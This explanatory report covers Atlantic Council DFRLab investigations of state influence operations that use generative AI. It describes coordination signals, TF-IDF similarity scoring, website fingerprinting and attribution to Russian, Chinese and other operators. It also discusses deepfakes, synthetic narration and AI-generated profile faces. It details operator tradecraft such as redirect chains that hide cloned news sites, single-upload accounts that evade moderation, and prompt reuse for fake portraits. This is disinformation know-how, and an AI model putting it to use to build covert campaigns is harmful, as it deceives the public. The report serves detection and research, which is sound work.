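# Atlantic Council DFRLab investigations of generative AI in state influence operations

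## What is the DFRLab, and how does it link a campaign to a state?

The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) is a research centre at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank on foreign affairs. It investigates influence operations, which are coordinated efforts to sway opinion while hiding who is behind them. Its researchers rely on open sources (material anyone can inspect), such as social media posts, domain registrations and archived web pages. Since 2022 the lab has documented campaigns that use generative AI, software that produces new text, images, audio or video. Some spread deepfakes, which are video or audio made or altered with AI to show a real person saying or doing something they did not. Others use AI-generated personas, which are fake accounts whose face, and sometimes biography or posts, came from an AI model.

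### The organisation, its funding and its critics

The Atlantic Council set up DFRLab in 2016. DFRLab says its original purpose was to analyse disinformation about the Russian invasion of eastern Ukraine and to prove Russian presence there using open-source methods. It now also investigates information operations by other states, and the Atlantic Council says it has conducted more than 1,000 investigations. The lab also trains investigators and advises on policy. It says it has more than 30 experts and staff on five continents. It often works with outside partners, and the bylines in its *Latest publications* include the Armenian news outlet CivilNet and the firm LetsData.

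The Atlantic Council's *2025 honor roll of contributors* (2026) covers the whole think tank and does not show how much money reaches the lab. Donors of $1 million or more include the US Departments of Defense and State, the embassy of the United Arab Emirates and the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. Google gave between $250,000 and $499,999, and Meta and Microsoft each gave between $100,000 and $249,999. Meta was in the top band in the Atlantic Council's *2023 Honor roll of contributors* (2024). These donations create a potential conflict of interest because the lab studies campaigns on Meta's platforms and campaigns by rivals of the United States. The Atlantic Council's *Intellectual Independence Policy* requires donors to agree that the Council keeps control of the content and conclusions of the work they sponsor.

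The journalist Matt Taibbi attacked the lab's accuracy and funding in *New Knowledge, the Global Engagement Center, and State-Sponsored Blacklists* (2023), part of the Twitter Files, a series based on Twitter's internal correspondence. In June 2021 a DFRLab analyst had sent Twitter a list of about 40,000 accounts that the lab suspected of working, for pay or as volunteers, for India's ruling party, the BJP. Yoel Roth, Twitter's head of trust and safety, spot-checked the list and replied that virtually all the accounts he had looked at appeared to be real people. Taibbi later found many ordinary Americans on it. He also objected to the lab's grants from the Global Engagement Center (GEC), a now-closed State Department office that countered foreign propaganda. In May 2023 three House Republicans cited press coverage of the list in *Letter to Secretary Blinken regarding GEC* (McCaul, Mast and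 Issa, 2023).

Graham Brookie, the lab's senior director, replied that the GEC grants had "an exclusively international focus". He added that the lab never published the list, the work of a former researcher, because it "lacked confidence in its findings". That reason does not explain why an analyst sent the list to Twitter.

Another dispute concerns the Election Integrity Partnership, a consortium that tracked rumours about the 2020 US election. The lab was a founding partner, according to Tech Policy Press' *Graham Brookie*. Republican politicians and, in August 2026, a senior State Department official described the consortium as a way for the government to censor by proxy. DiResta (2026), who helped lead the consortium, rejects the charge in *The “GEC Files” Don’t Show a Censorship Operation*. She writes that the GEC submitted 15 tips, that none asked for censorship and that the consortium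 ignored six. Platforms took no detectable action on 65 percent of the web addresses the consortium reported to them.

### Three separate questions

Investigators of a suspected operation have to determine separately whether the accounts are coordinated, who runs them, and whether AI made the content, because one answer doesn't establish another. For example, coordinated accounts may belong to volunteers with no government involved, and a state campaign may not use AI.

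DFRLab's *Two coordinated networks, one domestic, one foreign* (2026) describes two sets of fake profiles that filled the comment sections of the same Filipino activists' Facebook pages. One set, aligned with the Philippine state, accused the activists of ties to the communist insurgency. The other belonged to Spamouflage, a long-running China-linked network of fake accounts on many platforms, and attacked President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. Both posted formulaic comments and AI-generated images, so their use of AI didn't help distinguish the two operators. The lab separated them by their messages and by the connections between their accounts.

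A network can also stay the same while its tools change. DFRLab's *China-linked Spamouflage targets Tibetan parliament-in-exile elections* (2026) reports that some of the Facebook profiles attacking the exile leader Penpa Tsering had already attacked him in July 2022. The lab attributes the cruder images from 2022 to a likely lack of access to AI-generated visuals. It calls the 2026 images AI-generated but does not explain how it reached that judgement, so the evidence for coordination is much better documented than the evidence for AI.

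### Signs of coordination

Identical posts are the most familiar sign of coordination. In the Philippine case, many profiles pasted the same comments and images and promoted the same six pages. DFRLab considered the profiles' shared "likes" a weak signal on their own. It treated the six pages as one operation because they also had similar names and content and had all appeared between February 26 and April 24, 2026.

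Posting hours can narrow the search for an operator. If hundreds of accounts stop posting at night, at weekends and on one country's public holidays, a plausible explanation is that paid staff run them during office hours there. The inference is weak without other evidence, because many countries share a time zone and scheduling software can imitate any timetable. Posting times are one of the clues in the case of Doppelganger, a Russian operation that imitates the websites of real news outlets.

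Reused accounts connect a new campaign to an old one. DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections*, published with CivilNet in July 2026, examines forty-five campaigns against Armenia by Storm-1516, a Russian operation that plants fabricated stories on fake news sites and spreads them through influencers and fake accounts. At least seven of the X accounts involved came from a commercial marketing network that Clemson University researchers had seen promoting Storm-1516 stories before Hungary's 2026 election. Such an overlap may only mean that two campaigns hired the same supplier. Fake profiles are also for sale. In the Philippine case, two Spamouflage profiles displayed the logo of a Telegram shop that sells Facebook accounts.

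Language can leave traces as well, such as the stray Russian words in some of Storm-1516's Armenian articles.

### Measuring how alike posts are

For the Armenian investigation, the researchers collected more than 1,650 posts on X. To find accounts that were posting from common templates, they needed to measure how similar the posts were without relying on a reader's impression. Their script turned each post into a list of numbers, one for each word or pair of consecutive words.

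Each number is the product of two quantities. Term frequency (TF) measures how often the term occurs in the post. Inverse document frequency (IDF) measures how rare the term is across the posts:

IDF = log (total number of posts ÷ number of posts containing the term)

A word that occurs in every post has an IDF of log 1, which is zero, so it drops out of the comparison. Rare words count for more. The script then compares two posts by cosine similarity. It multiplies their weights term by term, adds the products, and divides the total by the lengths of the two lists of weights multiplied together. A list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. Identical posts score 1 and posts with no terms in common score 0.

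This invented example leaves out word pairs to keep the arithmetic short. Among eight posts about a mayor, post A reads "Mayor secretly sold old bridge" and post B reads "Mayor secretly sold old bridge yesterday". Each word occurs once in its post, so its TF is 1 and its weight equals its IDF. The logarithms are to base 2, but another base would rescale every weight equally and leave the result unchanged.

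| Word | Posts containing it | IDF | Weight in A | Weight in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mayor | 8 of 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| secretly, sold, old, bridge (each) | 2 of 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| yesterday | 1 of 8 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The four shared words contribute 2 × 2 each, which makes 16. The length of A is √16 = 4 and the length of B is √(16 + 9) = 5. The similarity is 16 ÷ (4 × 5) = 0.80. A third post, "Mayor opens new school", shares only the word "mayor" with A. That word has no weight, so the two score 0.

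DFRLab treated similarity scores above 0.75 as high and as a sign of template-based posting, so A and B would meet the threshold. In the real data, six accounts each posted near-identical messages in eight to twelve campaigns. The same accounts stood out on a separate map of which accounts repeatedly appeared together in campaigns. Two of the most active accounts posted exactly the same text only twice, which the lab interpreted as coordination without automation.

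The lab states two limits. First, the investigators used Google Translate to put 56 of 529 messages into English before comparing them. Machine translation tends to turn varied phrasing into the same common English words, which may have raised some scores slightly. The second limit is harder to remove because people who write about the same event use the same names, places and terms whether or not anyone coordinates them. The IDF weighting discards words that every post contains, but it cannot discard phrases that half the posts took from the same headline. The lab compared posts only within a campaign and set the threshold high, but it acknowledges that the score cannot fully separate a shared topic from coordination.

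The AI model Claude Sonnet 4.6 helped write the script. The scores themselves come from the fixed formula, so anyone with the same posts can recalculate them.

### Website fingerprints

Operators who need dozens of websites usually reuse templates, code, hosting and registration details, and investigators can look for the repetitions. DFRLab sorts these signals into tiers.

| Tier | Examples | Use |
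|---|---|---|
| Strong | Shared tracking IDs, author accounts, email addresses or Gravatar (profile picture) accounts | Can link sites, because each reflects an operator's deliberate choice |
| Supporting | Shared IP addresses, design themes, page structure or images | Can link sites, because they point to reused infrastructure or content |
| Context | Same hosting company, popular plugins, common server software | Can reinforce other findings but never link sites independently |

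The investigators tested three groups of sites. The first was mostly throwaway sites and older domains that new operators seemed to have taken over. No two of these sites shared a tracking ID or an IP address. The lab still grouped ten of them together, mainly because nearly all used the same commercial design theme and the strongest pairs had page structures that were 80 to 88 percent similar. Unrelated sites typically score below 50 percent. The lab says much of the structural similarity comes from the shared theme and its settings, so these two signals overlap. One pair also shared a registered author.

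The evidence is firmer for the second group, eighteen Armenian-language sites. Image files on all eighteen had random-looking names drawn from the same restricted set of characters. The investigators found this pattern on none of the forty-three other Armenian outlets they used as a control. On May 13, 2026, the same image file appeared on fifteen of the sites within about 45 minutes. A single custom publishing tool would explain the file names, and central distribution would explain the timing.

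The third group, established Turkish news outlets, showed no meaningful coordination, although they were the first to report more than half of the stories. Two of them shared a byline, which counts as a strong signal of coordination, but the lab judged it to be ordinary syndication.

### From a network to a state

Attribution, the judgement about who runs a campaign, takes further evidence. DFRLab warns that its website analysis indicates a common origin for each of the first two groups but is not enough by itself to attribute them to Storm-1516 or to a named operator. The investigators had chosen sites that they or others already associated with Storm-1516, so the link to Russia came before the analysis. The research group CheckFirst had made that attribution for the eighteen Armenian-language sites.

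The evidence linking Storm-1516 to the Russian state likewise comes from other organisations. Microsoft describes the operation as a likely offshoot of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company known for running fake accounts. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, says the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organisation under US sanctions, may produce Storm-1516's content. The Washington Post reported an accusation that a suspected Russian military intelligence officer finances and coordinates the operation. VIGINUM corroborated links between the operation and this man but could not confirm his direct involvement.

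Similarly, in the Tibetan case, DFRLab has "high confidence" that the Spamouflage operation against the exile elections also runs on Facebook and Instagram. DFRLab is assessing which network the accounts belong to. The attribution of Spamouflage to Chinese law enforcement comes from Meta.

An attribution that the lab takes from another source can be no more reliable than the original. DFRLab's *Making sense of foreign interference claims* (2020) sets out an Attribution Score for grading claims by governments, companies, news outlets and civil society groups. A claim gets one point for each of 18 true-or-false statements that applies to it. DFRLab (2024) used an Attribution Score again in its tracker of alleged interference in that year's US election.

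Sometimes the lab links a campaign to an operator itself. Working with the think tank GLOBSEC, it used website forensics to link REST Media, an outlet aimed at Moldovan voters, to Rybar, a Russian actor under sanctions (DFRLab, 2025). In the Philippine case, the lab found five pieces of circumstantial evidence pointing to an army unit, the 2nd Civil-Military Operations Battalion. A page in the name of one of the battalion's companies followed two of the network's pages, each of which had fewer than 200 followers. Another company's page was one of only 35 followers of an account that had taken part in a one-day burst of identical anti-China posts. Some accounts that engaged with the network listed the armed forces or the battalion as their employer, though Facebook users can enter any employer on their profiles.

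From this evidence, DFRLab concluded with "moderate confidence" that the network was connected to the battalion or to people affiliated with it. The report says "could be connected" near the top and "likely affiliated" at the end. DFRLab notes that likes, follows and reposts show association but not control. It could not rule out that the operators were supporters of the unit or a private contractor, and it does not assert that the armed forces as an institution ordered the campaign.

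## How have Russia-linked campaigns used AI since the invasion of Ukraine?

Three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, a deepfake of President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainians to surrender appeared online. The Russia-linked campaigns that DFRLab has documented since then have mostly used AI for smaller tasks, such as narrating a video or illustrating a story. In each of the cases below, the lab either relied on someone else's attribution or made none.

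### The Zelensky deepfake of March 2022

On March 2, 2022, the Ukrainian government's Centre for Strategic Communication warned that Russia might be preparing a deepfake of Zelensky announcing a surrender.

On March 16, hackers broke into a news broadcast on the television channel Ukraine 24 and put a fake message from Zelensky in the on-screen ticker, according to DFRLab's *Russian War Report*. The message urged Ukrainians to stop fighting and give up their weapons, and claimed that he had tried to take the eastern region of Donbas, failed and fled Kyiv.

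The same day, "Operational", a pro-Kremlin channel on the messaging app Telegram, reported that hackers had placed a video on Ukrainian websites in which Zelensky delivered similar messages. The channel shared a copy whose metadata, the technical information stored with a file, listed a creation time two hours before the upload to Telegram. This timing would fit a fake released as soon as it was ready, but it is weak evidence because exporting or re-saving a video can give the copy a new creation time.

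Accounts on VKontakte, a Kremlin-owned social network similar to Facebook, then amplified both the ticker messages and the deepfake. Some Russian commenters speculated that Zelensky had uploaded the video himself in desperation and later changed his mind. The television channel quickly confirmed the hack, and Zelensky soon filmed a short reply that called the messages a childish provocation. Ukrainians mocked the video's poor picture and sound.

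DFRLab doesn't name the hackers or the maker of the deepfake. The Telegram channel and VKontakte accounts connect Russia to the video's distribution but don't show who made it. The lab also describes no forensic test of the video, though it hardly needed one to establish that the speech was fake, since Zelensky had denied it on camera.

### Synthetic narration on TikTok, 2023

In July 2023, anonymous TikTok accounts began accusing Oleksii Reznikov, then Ukraine's defence minister, of corruption. Their videos showed still photographs of luxury houses and cars while an AI-generated voice read a script. DFRLab's *Massive Russian influence operation targeted former Ukrainian defense minister on TikTok* (2023) reports the results of a joint investigation with BBC Verify, the broadcaster's fact-checking team.

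The first video DFRLab describes dates from July 7. Its narrator claimed that Reznikov's daughter, Anastasiya Shteinhauz, had bought a villa in Madrid through a shell company in Cyprus. The same day, another account posted a similar script with a different house and price. In a third video, on July 12, the villa was in Cannes and the price was €7 million. That video drew 1.7 million views. DFRLab searched the web for other copies of the villa's picture and found the Cannes property still on sale for €11.75 million.

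Almost every account posted a single video and used a celebrity's picture or a stock photo as its profile picture. TikTok told the BBC's *Ukraine war* investigators that this tactic was new and was meant to avoid detection and manipulate the system that recommends videos. An account with one upload gives moderators little to compare, but it can still find an audience because TikTok shows people videos from accounts they don't follow.

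DFRLab noticed the campaign in late July, when accounts on X reposted the videos. BBC Verify then traced nearly 800 TikTok accounts by searching hashtags and following the app's recommendations. TikTok, which says it was already investigating, removed more than 12,800 accounts and called the campaign the largest information operation it had uncovered. The accounts had about 847,000 subscribers in total, an average of only 66 each, but DFRLab thinks the videos probably drew hundreds of millions of views. The videos appeared in at least seven languages. The Atlantic Council later listed mayors, heads of draft commissions and the president's office among the campaign's other targets.

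People with established audiences spread the story further. Yuri Shvetz, a former Soviet intelligence officer with 1.3 million YouTube subscribers, repeated the villa claim in a video that received about 783,000 views. One X account's repost of the Cannes video received more than 2.3 million views, although other users pointed out in a note that the house was still for sale. Pro-Kremlin news sites also repeated the story.

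The investigators identify only the narration of these videos as AI-made, and neither DFRLab nor the BBC explains how it recognised the voice as synthetic. On its own, a synthetic voice was weak evidence of a covert campaign in 2023, because TikTok offered every user a text-to-speech feature. It became useful to the investigators in combination with the single uploads and the recurring stories. Synthetic narration was probably convenient for the operators, since software can read a translated script aloud in each language without a native speaker.

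TikTok expressed confidence that the operation was based in Russia, but told the BBC that it was still investigating who was behind it. BBC Verify found circumstantial support, including mistakes typical of Russian speakers and phrases that exist only in Russian. Many videos also contained links to a website that Meta had exposed as part of a Russia-linked network imitating Western news outlets. That description fits Doppelganger, though the BBC does not name the operation. The public evidence points to Russia as the place of origin but does not identify a state agency or a contractor.

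Reznikov lost his post in September 2023, and his daughter told the BBC that the videos had contributed. Another possible explanation is a real scandal over inflated prices in the ministry's purchasing, although nobody had accused Reznikov personally of corruption. DFRLab thinks the scandal probably helped the videos spread.

### Doppelganger and Operation Undercut, 2024–2025

Operation Undercut runs in parallel with Doppelganger, the operation that clones news sites. Undercut promotes similar stories with AI-edited videos and images and out-of-context screenshots of genuine articles. DFRLab's *Cross-platform, multilingual Russian operations promote pro-Kremlin content* (February 2025) covers both operations on X, TikTok and the meme-sharing sites 9gag and America's Best Pics and Videos. The lab collected posts on X from December 12, 2024 to February 12, 2025 and sorted them into three types.

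| Post type on X | Accounts | Posts | Accounts suspended by February 21, 2025 | AI-made content identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four captioned images | 9,184 | 10,066 | 95% | None |
| Link to a cloned news site | No total given | No total given | No figure given | None |
| One image or video | 942 | 2,189 | 73% | Narration in most videos, and many images of politicians |

The four-image posts relied on volume. Accounts published the same set of pictures more than a hundred times within a few hours, attached the day's popular hashtags, and kept up a steady pace for about 20 hours. On February 3, 2025, for example, they attacked President Emmanuel Macron over the possible deployment of French troops to Ukraine. Accounts averaged 1.1 posts each, so suspending one usually prevented few further posts and did little to hinder the operators, who simply created replacements. DFRLab found no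 four-image post with notable organic engagement (reactions, comments and shares from real users outside the network).

The link posts sent readers to imitations of outlets such as *Le Parisien* in France, *Welt* in Germany and Walla in Israel. The link did not lead there directly:

1. The address in the post opened a first website, which forwarded the browser to a second.
2. A script on the second website forwarded the browser again, to a third site, with a key in the address.
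3. The third site used the key to select the cloned outlet and sent the reader to it.

A chain like this hides the fake outlet from anyone who checks only the address in the post. It also lets the operators replace a blocked link without rebuilding the clone.

On January 23, 2025, an account posing as an Israeli published a link post questioning the new ceasefire with Hamas. Within fifteen hours, more than three hundred accounts had pasted it over a thousand times in reply to unrelated posts, including conversations about Bitcoin and K-pop. It received over a thousand reposts but only about 8,000 views.

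AI appears mainly in the videos, which combined war footage, stock clips and pictures of European leaders. Most had AI-generated narration with subtitles, and DFRLab found what seemed to be translations of the same narration in different languages. Many also contained AI-generated images of politicians in unflattering situations. DFRLab also cites OpenAI as saying that accounts connected to Russian operations used OpenAI's tools to automate disinformation in several languages. That supports the general pattern but does not establish which software produced these videos.

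The videos also connect the two operations. Nine X accounts that began posting in German around November 2024 had earlier posted in Turkish, Polish, Russian and Ukrainian. Their older videos appeared to follow a series that the security company Recorded Future had linked to Operation Undercut. Identical videos appeared on America's Best Pics and Videos, where accounts mixed them with ordinary memes. One video dubbed into Polish briefly showed an X screen with Russian menus. The operators blurred the screen in later posts on other platforms.

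The lab identified twenty-four TikTok accounts with about 8.2 million views and 14,402 followers. Some used AI-generated profile pictures, while others used stolen photographs or national flags. They never posted at weekends, except on December 28, 2024, and they stopped entirely over the Russian New Year and Orthodox Christmas. That pattern fits paid staff on a Russian working calendar. TikTok had removed all but two of the accounts by February 24, 2025.

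The view count may be inflated. Identical comments in Russian, such as "Did you write this post yourself?", appeared under videos in other languages and were unrelated to their content. They were more common on videos with over 100,000 views. Several video and image posts on X also had suspiciously similar engagement figures, which suggests that one system boosted them. The gap between views and followers is weaker evidence of inflation, because TikTok can recommend a video to people who don't follow the account. DFRLab concludes only that the network may have bought or manufactured some of its apparent popularity, so the figure of 8.2 million views is not a reliable count of viewers.

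The lab's TikTok figures contain two mistakes. The lab dates some activity to May through October 2025, months after it published the report, but evidently means 2024. Its video counts by language add up to 1,013, not the 1,057 it gives as the total.

DFRLab bases its attribution on earlier findings against three sanctioned Russian organisations: the Social Design Agency, Structura and ANO Dialog. The US Justice Department went further in September 2024, saying that they ran Doppelganger under the direction of Russia's presidential administration. The lab's own observations of working days and Russian-language menus are consistent with that account but are not enough to identify the organisations.

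### Storm-1516 in Armenia, 2025–2026

Storm-1516 puts more effort into individual stories than Doppelganger does. Researchers at Clemson University first identified it in December 2023, according to Facta's *Storm-1516, the pro-Russian disinformation operation threatening the public debate* (2025). Some of its videos use actors who pose as whistle-blowers, and others use AI. Microsoft recorded more than 1,000 AI-generated videos for the network in the first three months of 2026, according to The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia's disinformation networks*. The US Treasury sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, which may produce Storm-1516's content, for directing and subsidising deepfakes and disinformation about candidates in the 2024 US election.

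Most of the forty-five campaigns against Armenia that DFRLab and CivilNet examined aimed to discredit Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan before the parliamentary elections of June 2026. The accusations against him included handing over territory, planning to admit 250,000 refugees and banning statues of Jesus. When established Turkish outlets carried a story first, accounts on X promoted their articles as "Turkish media reports", which made the claims look independently confirmed. The lab did not establish that the Turkish outlets knowingly took part.

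DFRLab believes with moderate confidence that some of the people who spread the stories may have done it for money. A screenshot appeared to show someone offering a French user €100 to post a video about Pashinyan, though the lab could not confirm it. The French agency VIGINUM separately reported that Storm-1516's operators paid accounts directly. In a sample of fifteen campaigns, 91 percent of the posts on X were in English, and only two campaigns included any in Armenian. The lab concludes that the operators mainly wanted to shape how outsiders saw Armenia.

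The clearest trace of automation is in the Armenian-language articles on three websites: armeniadaily.am, dailyarmenia.am and armenianinsider.am. The first two addresses had belonged to an Armenian news company and a travel firm until about 2019, and new owners registered them in late 2025. The articles are in fluent Armenian, but Russian breaks through in two ways:

- **Whole Russian words.** The verb *заявил* ("stated") appears untranslated in five articles, in the position where a Russian journalist would put it after a quotation. The word *якобы* ("allegedly") appears once on each of two sites.
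- **Hybrid words.** In *штаб-квартիրում* ("at the headquarters"), a Russian stem in Cyrillic letters carries a correct Armenian ending in Armenian letters. A similar hybrid joins the Russian stem for "forensic" to an Armenian adjective ending.

A person is unlikely to attach an Armenian ending to the Russian word for "headquarters". Someone who can inflect a noun correctly in Armenian would normally know the Armenian word, and would have to change keyboards mid-word to type the hybrid. Translation software and language models assemble text from fragments of words, so they can leave one fragment in the source language and continue in the target language. One of the articles also contained stray English and Chinese, which points to multilingual software more than to a bilingual writer. DFRLab found no comparable Russian fragments in the mainstream Armenian outlets it sampled.

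The lab therefore suspects an automated pipeline, in which software turns Russian material into Armenian articles with little human checking. It has not seen the software or the Russian originals, and it calls the mechanism "suspected rather than confirmed". Someone could have produced the same errors by pasting machine translations into the sites by hand. The traces concern only these three websites, and they don't show that the operators are in Russia, because many Armenians speak Russian. DFRLab's conclusion says the Russian words "confirm" that the operators are likely Russian speakers who rely on automated translation, but the evidence better supports the more cautious wording.

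John Mark Dougan, a former American police officer who runs the CopyCop website network, may have built the sites. They use the same commercial design theme as other sites in their group, which fits CopyCop's habits. VIGINUM says CopyCop publishes material for several Russian operations and names Storm-1516 as one of the main beneficiaries. Anyone can buy the theme, so the resemblance does not prove that Dougan was involved.

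Storm-1516 may also be relying less on AI-written websites. According to VIGINUM and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, it has increasingly moved from easily recognised fake sites and AI-generated content farms to placing its stories in legitimate foreign outlets.

### The Baltic fakes of summer 2026

Storm-1516 still used cloned websites and the logos of reputable media in its next documented campaigns. DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026) describes four falsehoods about Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania that circulated between July 30 and August 17. X accounts previously linked to the operation started or helped spread each one.

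The Ukrainian fact-checking organisation StopFake examined one story from this period in detail. On August 6, posts on X claimed that debris from a Ukrainian drone had damaged two Portuguese F-16 fighters at Ämari Air Base in Estonia. The posts linked to a copy of the defence news site The Defense Post, at an address registered three days earlier. The video combined genuine NATO footage from 2025 with AI-generated pictures of drone wreckage beside parked jets. StopFake does not attribute the fake to Storm-1516, but the date, target and cloned outlet suggest that it was one of the four.

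The finding that the wreckage was AI-generated rests on three detection tools, which all rated the images highly likely to be synthetic. StopFake itself advises caution about such tools, but other evidence disproves the story. The Portuguese detachment had handed the mission to Turkish forces on July 31, so its jets were no longer at the base. Estonian fact-checkers at Propastop found that the forgers had inserted their text into a real article about an anti-submarine system and left its original headline in the page's code.

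A fake Euronews video report appeared a week later, claiming that a Ukrainian soldier had killed three NATO servicemen during an exercise in Latvia. Malashenko (2026), in *Euronews Did NOT Publish Report*, traced the claim to an August 13 post by the X account @ROYALMRBADNEWS. DFRLab lists the same account among those that introduced the Baltic falsehoods. Euronews (2026) confirmed that it had not produced the video, and the Latvian army denied that the shooting had happened.

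DFRLab describes Storm-1516 as "publicly attributed to Russia’s military intelligence", the GRU, and says the cloned outlets are characteristic of GRU-attributed campaigns. Cloning is weak evidence of a GRU link because Doppelganger, which investigators attribute to other organisations, also clones news outlets. The history of the X accounts is better evidence connecting the Baltic stories to Storm-1516, but attributing Storm-1516 to the GRU depends on work by others.

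## What have AI-generated faces and images done for fake-account networks?

Operators who use photographs of real people as profile pictures for fake accounts risk exposure through a reverse image search, which finds other copies of a picture online. A newly generated face avoids this risk because no earlier copies exist. Image generators also make it easy to illustrate posts. In DFRLab's cases, these tools helped operators invent people quickly, but few of the networks drew much response from real users.

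### From random faces to written prompts

DFRLab's *The evolving role of AI-generated media in shaping disinformation campaigns*, published in May 2025, compares two generations of software behind fake profile pictures. The older kind is the generative adversarial network, or GAN. It consists of two neural networks (programs that learn patterns from examples) that train against each other:

1. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image.
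2. The discriminator looks at generated images and real photographs and estimates which are real.
3. Both networks adjust after each round, so the discriminator gets better at spotting fakes and the generator gets better at fooling it.
4. After training, the generator works alone and turns each new list of random numbers into a new face.

DFRLab describes the contest as if it took place for every picture, but it belongs to the training.

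In 2019 the website This Person Does Not Exist made AI-generated faces free to anyone. It showed a random face each time a visitor reloaded the page, and the visitor could not choose the person's age, clothes or surroundings. Operators of fake accounts adopted these faces widely. DFRLab's *Russia-based Facebook operation targeted Europe with anti-Ukraine messaging* (2022) describes AI-generated profile images on some of the network's accounts, alongside photographs of real people.

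A diffusion model learns by a different method. During training, software adds random noise to pictures, and the model learns to estimate the noise so that it can remove it. It then makes a new picture as follows:

1. The user writes a prompt, which the software splits into fragments and converts into numbers.
2. The model starts from an image of pure random noise.
3. It estimates what to remove to bring the image closer to the prompt, and removes a little.
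4. It repeats this step until a clear picture emerges.

The user can specify the person, the clothes and the place in the prompt. DFRLab used Midjourney, a commercial image generator, to put a person in front of the Statue of Liberty, the Eiffel Tower and other landmarks. The lab also changed the frames of a person's glasses and removed the glasses. With a GAN website, an operator would have had to reload the page until a suitable image happened to appear.

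DFRLab uses "diffusion models" loosely for all tools that make images from text, including newer systems that process several kinds of data together. When the lab asked Midjourney for a picture of a DFRLab researcher, the image showed a person in business clothes in front of screens. OpenAI's GPT-4o added the Atlantic Council's branding, typeface and colours.

### Which signs of fakery still help?

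The change of software made much of the public advice on spotting fake faces obsolete. This table compares the signs that DFRLab describes.

| Detail | GAN faces | Text-to-image portraits, as of spring 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Glasses and jewellery | Often mismatched or misshapen | Usually correct |
| Background | Often incoherent | Believable, or blurred and generic |
| Clothing | Strange collars and textures | Mostly sound, but patterned fabric can be irregular |
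| Skin and lighting | Fairly ordinary, like the Flickr photographs in the training data | Very smooth skin, soft studio-like light and high contrast |
| Hands and lettering | Rarely in a headshot | Occasional wrong fingers and misspelled words |

Errors in repeated objects were once a more reliable sign that an image was AI-generated. In 2023, an AI-generated picture of an explosion near the Pentagon went viral, and the verified account of the Russian state outlet RT shared it. The picture had unevenly spaced fence bars and irregular windows. DFRLab says such errors have become less common.

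Other clues appear only when investigators compare accounts. In one network, DFRLab found slightly different versions of the same man on several profiles. Midjourney can produce variations of a character and offers four images at a time, so the lab thought it was the likely source. The lab also suggested that a set of fewer than four lookalikes might point to undiscovered accounts. That is a useful lead, but the operators may have discarded the other images.

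Visual signs are weak evidence when a picture could come from a late-2026 image model. DFRLab's examples come from tools available by spring 2025, and the lab had already noticed that hands were improving and that GPT-4o was correcting misspelled text, so a lack of mistakes doesn't prove that a portrait shows a real person. Smooth skin and studio lighting don't prove that a portrait is AI-generated, because professional headshots and retouched photographs have them too. DFRLab gives no error rates for these signs. Variants of one face on supposedly unrelated accounts are better evidence because they don't depend on a flaw in the image, though an operator can avoid them by writing a different prompt for each account.

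### Invented people and their ties to states

Before COP28, the UN climate summit held in the United Arab Emirates in late 2023, a network of fake accounts on X promoted the summit's president, Sultan Al Jaber. Their profile pictures included GAN faces and portraits that may have come from newer tools. Several portraits showed women near UAE landmarks in almost the same composition. To see how operators might have made them, DFRLab gave several image generators the prompt "Image of a(n) [insert nationality] woman standing in front of a monument". The generators tended to place each woman beside a famous landmark in her own country. The operators could therefore have made the portraits by reusing one prompt and changing a single word, though the experiment doesn't prove that they did.

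DFRLab does not name an operator for these accounts. Others had noticed similar activity earlier. AFP's *Fake Twitter blondes promote UAE climate summit* (2023) describes fake accounts that praised Al Jaber, including one whose profile picture still showed the web address of an online face generator. According to CarbonCopy's *Research identifies bots engaged in greenwashing during COP28*, the researcher Marc Owen Jones found at least 7,000 accounts that appeared to be associated with the UAE or an aligned entity. Neither report shows that DFRLab's network was part of the same operation.

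The May 2025 report says a Facebook advertising campaign for a pro-Russian party in Moldova used profile pictures from DALL-E 2, an OpenAI image generator. DFRLab's original investigation, *Inauthentic Facebook campaign promoted pro-Russian Shor Party messaging in Moldova* (2023), treated the ads and the fake accounts as separate activities. Fifteen anonymous pages spent $26,961 on 83 ads between February and April 2023, and the ads reached millions of people before Facebook removed them. At least 138 fake accounts pasted identical comments, mostly under posts on pages connected with the party. DFRLab found DALL-E 2 watermarks on some of these commenters' profile pictures but called the commenters only "potentially related" to the ads, so the ads' reach is not evidence that the AI-generated faces worked.

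The DALL-E 2 pictures showed upper bodies as well as faces, which made them look more like ordinary photographs. The accounts were otherwise carelessly disguised. None had friends, and one still displayed a post in Vietnamese with a photograph of someone else. DFRLab did not identify who ran the accounts. The connection to Russia comes from the party. The European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom had sanctioned its leaders for conspiring with Russia to destabilise Moldova.

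The evidence about the operator is more detailed for STOIC, a marketing firm in Tel Aviv. DFRLab investigated two networks before anyone had publicly attributed them to the firm, and their profile pictures differed:

- **Stock photographs.** DFRLab's *Suspicious accounts on X amplify allegations against UNRWA* (2024) covers accounts that attacked the UN agency for Palestinian refugees. A reverse image search traced 108 of 114 profile pictures to publicly available images. Three accounts used the same photograph of a dead Broadway performer.
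- **GAN faces.** DFRLab's *Inauthentic campaign amplifying Islamophobic content targeting Canadians* (2024) counts 18 likely GAN faces on Facebook and more than 50 on X. One Facebook user had left the This Person Does Not Exist label in the picture, and four others had tried to erase it. Twelve accounts switched to GAN faces on the same day.

A third network, of more than fifty accounts on X, accused Qatar of sponsoring the student protests at US universities in spring 2024. DFRLab's *Inauthentic X accounts targeted American and Canadian politicians amid student protests* (2024) describes a mixture of GAN faces and much more realistic portraits. One portrait showed a man wearing his tie backwards. The operators had tried to match pictures to biographies. For example, all fourteen accounts that claimed to be in Atlanta used pictures of Black people.

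The case for linking this third network to STOIC is circumstantial. At least twelve accounts promoted a website that Meta and OpenAI say supported STOIC's operation, and forty-three accounts last posted on May 28, 2024, the same week the two companies published their findings about the firm. In December 2024 DFRLab considered the link "difficult to prove with certainty". By May 2025 it put the number of accounts with realistic portraits at more than 100 and described the operation as "likely tied to the same group", without explaining the firmer wording.

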